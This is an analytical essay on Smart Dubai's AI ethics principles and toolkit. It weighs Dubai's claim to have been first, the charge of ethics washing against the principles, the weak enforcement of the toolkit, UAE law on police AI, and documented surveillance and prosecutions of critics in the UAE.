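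Academics have also studied Smart Dubai for reasons other than ethics. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025) compares Kuwait and the UAE, using Smart Dubai as a case study. It praises the technical performance of DubaiNow, the city's app for public services, but criticises both countries' national AI strategies for lacking enforceable ethics mechanisms, such as compulsory audits or fines.

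### The claim to be first

In its launch release, Smart Dubai called the self-assessment tool the first in the world to be endorsed by a city government. Gulf News, in a report based on the release, described it only as "a city-government endorsed" tool. In later announcements, Smart Dubai made the broader claim that Dubai was the first city to set out a voluntary approach to fair and accountable AI.

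San Francisco has a good claim to have acted before Dubai. In September 2018, four months before Dubai's launch, the Center for Government Excellence at Johns Hopkins University released a toolkit it had developed with DataSF, the city's data office. Route Fifty's *Making Algorithms Less Biased* (2018) explains that officials answer questions about an algorithm, such as whether it relies on old data that could carry historical bias. The toolkit uses the answers to produce a risk score and suggest ways to reduce the risk. New York City had already tried it on the automation behind its teacher evaluations.

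San Francisco played a substantial role in the toolkit. Government Technology traced the idea to conversations between the university centre and DataSF, and credited the city's former chief data officer with an important part in the work. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the City and County of San Francisco among the toolkit's makers.

The broader claim is therefore wrong, unless "voluntary approach" is read very narrowly. Dubai may still have been the first city whose government issued its own principles and a matching questionnaire for companies as well as public bodies. A university released the American toolkit, which was for government officials.

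## Whether the UAE's surveillance record undermines the principles

Critics have accused Gulf governments of publishing AI ethics documents to look more responsible than they are. Applied to the Dubai principles, the argument has four steps:

1. Smart Dubai promised AI systems that would be accountable and transparent and would respect privacy, freedom and dignity.
2. Nobody enforces these promises.
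3. The UAE runs intrusive surveillance and imprisons its critics.
4. The principles therefore earn Dubai credit that its conduct doesn't support.

The argument ends with a charge of ethics washing, which means publishing ethical commitments to gain credit or avoid regulation without changing conduct. No critic appears to have made this charge against the Dubai principles specifically.

### Where the charge comes from

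Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited the term to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner complained that companies and governments were treating ethics as an "easy" or "soft" alternative to regulation. His government example was the European Commission, which planned to base non-binding ethics guidelines on rights Europeans already had in law.

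If Dubai's government was ethics washing, it more likely wanted a better reputation than to keep regulators away, as a company might, because it makes its own laws. Smart Dubai was open about wanting a better reputation, and said at the launch that the guidelines would "elevate the city's position as a thought leader".

Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* comes closest to a direct accusation. It accuses Gulf states of ethics washing and discusses Dubai's police cameras, but the policy documents it covers are Saudi Arabia's 2023 AI principles and the UAE's 2017 national AI strategy. In *Beyond Techwashing*, a 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, Al Khatib argued that national security is central to the UAE's AI policy and that "openness" and "transparency" often serve as marketing terms. The essay's examples are language models from Abu Dhabi, not Dubai's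 toolkit, and it wrongly calls Dubai's ruler the world's first AI minister.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) criticised the whole field and dealt with Dubai's document only as one of the 84 in the Zurich survey. Rights groups that report on surveillance in the UAE generally write about police, courts and spyware, not AI ethics guidelines.

### What Smart Dubai promised

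Dubai's principles never mention human rights, so it would be an overstatement to accuse Smart Dubai of breaking a promise about them. Saudi Arabia's principles, which are also non-binding, generally prohibit the use of AI for mass surveillance, according to the Arab Center. Smart Dubai made no such promise, so the city's cameras contradict its principles less directly than mass surveillance with AI would contradict Saudi Arabia's.

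The commitments still conflict with some kinds of policing. It is hard to call a system "transparent" if it tracks people without their knowledge, or "accountable" if its operator answers to no outside body. The Arab Center also says that Gulf frameworks exempt security uses from their rules on responsible AI. Dubai's twelve commitments contain no such exemption, which strengthens the critics' case because Dubai Police can't claim that the text was never meant for them.

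### Whether anyone can enforce the promises

Outside the Roads and Transport Authority, which made the toolkit compulsory for its own systems, organisations can ignore the principles without penalty. In his paper, Mittelstadt explains why this matters by comparing AI with medicine, where ethical principles have had real influence. Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health and owe duties to those patients. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and medical boards that can punish negligence. Most AI developers don't hold a professional licence that could be revoked, as a doctor's can.

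Mittelstadt also cited a meta-analysis of codes of ethics, which found that the existence of a code alone had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. By that standard, the toolkit was most likely to change behaviour at the transport authority and at DEWA, the electricity and water utility, which set its own minimum score. It was much less likely to do so at a private firm that could download the questionnaire and then ignore it.

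Mittelstadt worried most about private developers. He allowed that when governments use AI, a commitment to the public may be implicit in political institutions. The UAE's institutions give little assurance of such a commitment. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 0 out of 4 each for judicial independence, open government and free media.

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious ethical frameworks from "thin" ones. The toolkit does poorly on most of them.

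| Wagner's criterion | Smart Dubai's toolkit |
|---|---|
| Early and regular engagement with everyone affected | Smart Dubai consulted public bodies and companies and invited feedback, but named no group representing the public |
| Independent outside oversight | None; Smart Dubai ruled out audits and checks |
| Transparency about why decisions were taken | The guidelines and scoring formula are public, but organisations need not publish their answers |
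| A stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them | The list is stable; Smart Dubai cited a benchmarking exercise but gave few reasons |
| Ethics must not replace fundamental or human rights | No commitment mentions rights |
| A clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law | No commitment refers to a law |

Wagner thought that the European Commission and Google DeepMind, like Dubai, had failed to meet many of the criteria.

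### The law on police AI and government data

Weak guidelines matter more when no binding law protects people from misuse of AI by the police. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, found that as of March 2026 the UAE had no legislation on AI in criminal proceedings and no comprehensive AI law, only non-binding general guidelines. The survey lists the federal ethics guide of 2022, a 2023 guide to using AI in government services and the 2024 Charter, but not the Dubai principles.

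The federal data protection law of 2021 looks more promising because it gives people a right to information about automated decisions and a right to object to decisions made solely by automated processing, particularly those with legal effects. However, the Oxford Institute notes that the law applies only to private entities and expressly excludes government data. A job applicant could therefore object to being rejected by a private employer's software, but the law would not let the same person object to being wrongly flagged as a suspect by a police camera system.

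Ordinary rules of criminal procedure, including those on evidence, still apply, so a defendant could in principle challenge an AI system's output in court. The survey found no reported formal review of an AI system used in criminal justice, and no sanctions for misuse. Legal professionals in Dubai's judiciary must take a course on ethical AI and the governance of algorithms. But the technology is spreading faster than the rules, and officials also plan to use AI to detect patterns that suggest a crime is about to happen.

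Smart Dubai's defence that the field was too immature for fixed rules in 2019 is weaker for police use of personal data than for AI in general. By 2021 the federal government had written fixed rules on personal data, including rules on automated decisions, but it exempted its own agencies, which the immaturity of the technology can't explain.

A second defence is that most governments also relied on voluntary guidelines, as AlgorithmWatch's inventory shows. But a voluntary code's weakness matters more where people have few other protections. Someone harmed by a government AI system in the UAE has far fewer ways to seek redress than someone in a country with independent courts, a free press and privacy laws that bind the police.

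### Surveillance by Dubai's own police

On 30 November 2023, as the COP28 climate summit opened in Dubai, Human Rights Watch warned in *UAE* (2023) that delegates would be under extensive surveillance from the moment they landed. It noted that Dubai's ruler had boasted of more than 300,000 cameras in the city. It also described Oyoon, a surveillance system that links cameras to databases of face photographs and can track people around the city.

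Oyoon belongs to Dubai Police, an emirate-level force, and was running before Smart Dubai published its principles. According to the Oxford survey, AI-powered cameras helped the force arrest 319 wanted suspects in 2018, when the system had just over 5,000 cameras. Catching wanted suspects is ordinary police work, and many of the people the cameras protect presumably welcome them. But Human Rights Watch considers facial recognition in public spaces a violation of international human rights standards. Someone with a less strict view would still want to know whom the police may track, how long they keep the data and who oversees them. The Arab Center found little transparency about how the authorities collect and store the data.

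The Emirati committee that organised the summit told the Associated Press that any allegations of privacy breaches were "unfounded" (Gambrell, *At UN climate talks, cameras are everywhere*, December 2023). It said that only the UN's security department had access to camera data from the zone where delegates negotiated. Emirati security services kept control of footage from the public zone and the rest of the city.

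The summit also shows how hard it can be to separate one authority from another. More than 12,000 cameras at the Dubai site came from Presight, a company spun off from the Abu Dhabi firm G42, which the federal government's national security adviser oversees. Gambrell reported that Dubai Police partnered in late 2016 with an affiliate of another Abu Dhabi firm, DarkMatter, to pool surveillance video and track anyone in the emirate.

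All this is good evidence of what Dubai's cameras can do, but weaker evidence of abuse. Human Rights Watch's statement describes several people the UAE imprisoned for what they wrote or said, but none whom the police found through Oyoon.

Two accounts from 2026 come closer to showing harm. Both concern events after the start of Iran's missile and drone attacks on the UAE, which followed US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February. In the first, Dubai Police lured an airline employee who had shared an image of bomb damage in a private WhatsApp group to a meeting, arrested him and passed the case to the State Security Prosecution. Clarke reported for the British radio station LBC, in *Airline worker arrested by Dubai police after sharing photos of bomb damage*, that the police had learned of the material "through electronic monitoring operations".

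The quotation comes from a police report made public by Detained in Dubai, a London-based campaign group. It doesn't establish how the police found the image. The Free Press Journal's *Dubai Police ‘Tracked’ Private WhatsApp Chat To Nab Airline Staff* reports that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, said messages remain encrypted and only participants can read them. It adds that another member of the group might have leaked the clip. If so, the case is still troubling as a punishment for private speech, but it isn't evidence that the police intercepted messages, let alone that they used AI.

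The other account concerns a Shia mosque in the Bur Dubai district. In interviews that appear in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United Arab Emirates*, nine Pakistani workers told the labour rights group Equidem that security staff had scanned their identity cards at the entrance. They said police officers later confirmed using the scans to identify and track them. The evidence is the workers' own testimony, but nine similar accounts are harder to dismiss than one. They also fit a wider pattern. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2026) reported in November that the UAE authorities had arbitrarily detained at least five Shia foreign residents since February. Scanning a card needs no AI, but using mosque attendance to choose whom to arrest plainly conflicts with a commitment to privacy and dignity.

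### Federal and Abu Dhabi cases

Federal authorities carried out the best-documented punishments of dissent in the UAE. They arrested Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights defender, in 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018 for offences that included harming the state's reputation. The evidence came from his phone after it was infected with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The company has repeatedly denied knowing how customers use it.

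A second case ended in March 2025, when a federal court upheld the convictions of Mansoor and 52 others in a mass trial, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026). Forty-three of the 53 received life sentences, and Mansoor received 15 years. The state accused the defendants of setting up a secret terrorist organisation. Human Rights Watch says the charges arose from peaceful activism, particularly the founding of an advocacy group in 2010, and that most of the defendants had already stood trial on similar grounds in 2013. Mansoor sits on one of Human Rights Watch's advisory committees, so the organisation isn't a neutral observer of his case. But Amnesty International's *United Arab Emirates* also concluded that the trial was unfair.

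The strongest evidence of state hacking comes from a US court case. In 2021, three former US intelligence and military officials admitted providing the UAE with sophisticated hacking technology while working for DarkMatter, and agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges. DarkMatter had for years denied carrying out cyberattacks.

Arrests rose sharply during the 2026 conflict. *Criminalizing Truth* (2026), a joint statement by the Committee to Protect Journalists and other rights groups, reports that Abu Dhabi police arrested at least 375 people suspected of filming attacks and sharing misleading information. The federal Attorney General ordered 35 more arrests. Officials said they wanted to protect national security and make sure that information about attacks came only from official sources, according to Politis' *UAE threatens jail for filming or sharing footage of missile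 attacks*.

These wartime arrests are weaker evidence against the UAE than Mansoor's case. Many countries restrict the filming of attacks during a conflict, as The Irish Times' *British tourist among 20 charged in Dubai* (2026) points out. But the federal cybercrime law behind the prosecutions dates from 2021, and the authorities were detaining critics before the war. Human Rights Watch's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes a South Sudanese political commentator who had spent a year in a UAE prison without charge by September 2026.

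Country indexes broadly agree with the rights groups. Freedom House's 2025 internet freedom assessment, *United Arab Emirates*, gave the country 28 out of 100, and 0 out of 6 on whether state surveillance infringes users' privacy. It also cut the score on punishment for online activity from 2 to 0, citing the sentences of Mansoor and four others. The UAE rose from 164th to 158th of 180 countries in Reporters Without Borders' 2026 press freedom index (State Media Monitor, 2026), but it is still in the lowest category. These scores cover the whole country, so they can't show whether Dubai is better or worse than Abu Dhabi.

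### How much a city office can answer for

It would be unfair to treat Mansoor's case, the hacking and most of the wartime arrests as breaches of Smart Dubai's principles. A city's digital office doesn't command federal prosecutors, buy spyware or run Abu Dhabi's police. Freedom House describes the federation as led in practice by Abu Dhabi, and nothing suggests that Smart Dubai had any say in these matters.

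The reply doesn't hold for Dubai Police, which answers to the same emirate's government as Smart Dubai. Smart Dubai also worked with the police on AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, the 2019 article in Cities Today that closely followed the official account, says Smart Dubai's AI Lab had developed uses of AI across city services, "from police and security" to education. The head of the police force's AI department sat on the AI Ethics Advisory Board. Smart Dubai could therefore have asked the force to assess Oyoon with the toolkit, even if it couldn't compel the force to do so.

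There is no sign that Dubai applied its AI ethics toolkit to Oyoon, the police surveillance system that has perhaps the greatest power over people's freedom of any AI system in the city. None of the 31 systems with announced assessments was a police system; they included solar forecasts and a school finder. The article mentions no police project, and nothing shows that the AI Lab helped to build Oyoon.

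### Whether the credit is undeserved

Ethics washing also requires that someone gets credit for the commitments. The Dubai principles have earned modest credit, mostly through listings in inventories and a few friendly articles. Human Rights Watch argues that the UAE has spent decades trying to improve its image abroad, and points to a federal Soft Power Strategy from 2017. This makes a reputational motive plausible for the principles too, though a government with that motive could also want its engineers to build fairer systems. Neither the strategy nor Smart Dubai's stated ambitions show that the office meant to distract anyone from surveillance.

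Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that attacks on ethics washing can turn into "ethics bashing", in which people dismiss ethics itself as trivial. The warning applies here because the transport authority's staff may have found problems by using the questionnaire, and Mansoor's imprisonment has no bearing on whether they did.

The criticism is fair when someone cites the principles as evidence that Dubai's government as a whole handles people's data responsibly. The principles can't support that claim, because they don't bind the police, no outsider checks the results, and Dubai has published no assessment of the systems that worry critics most. The criticism is much less fair when applied to Smart Dubai's work with the utilities.

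The Arab Center says campaigners can still use even hollow frameworks to hold governments to their own words. Dubai's commitments to privacy, transparency and accountability are clear enough for this. But Human Rights Watch said in 2023 that the UAE had no independent civil society left, so for now campaigners would have to work from abroad.
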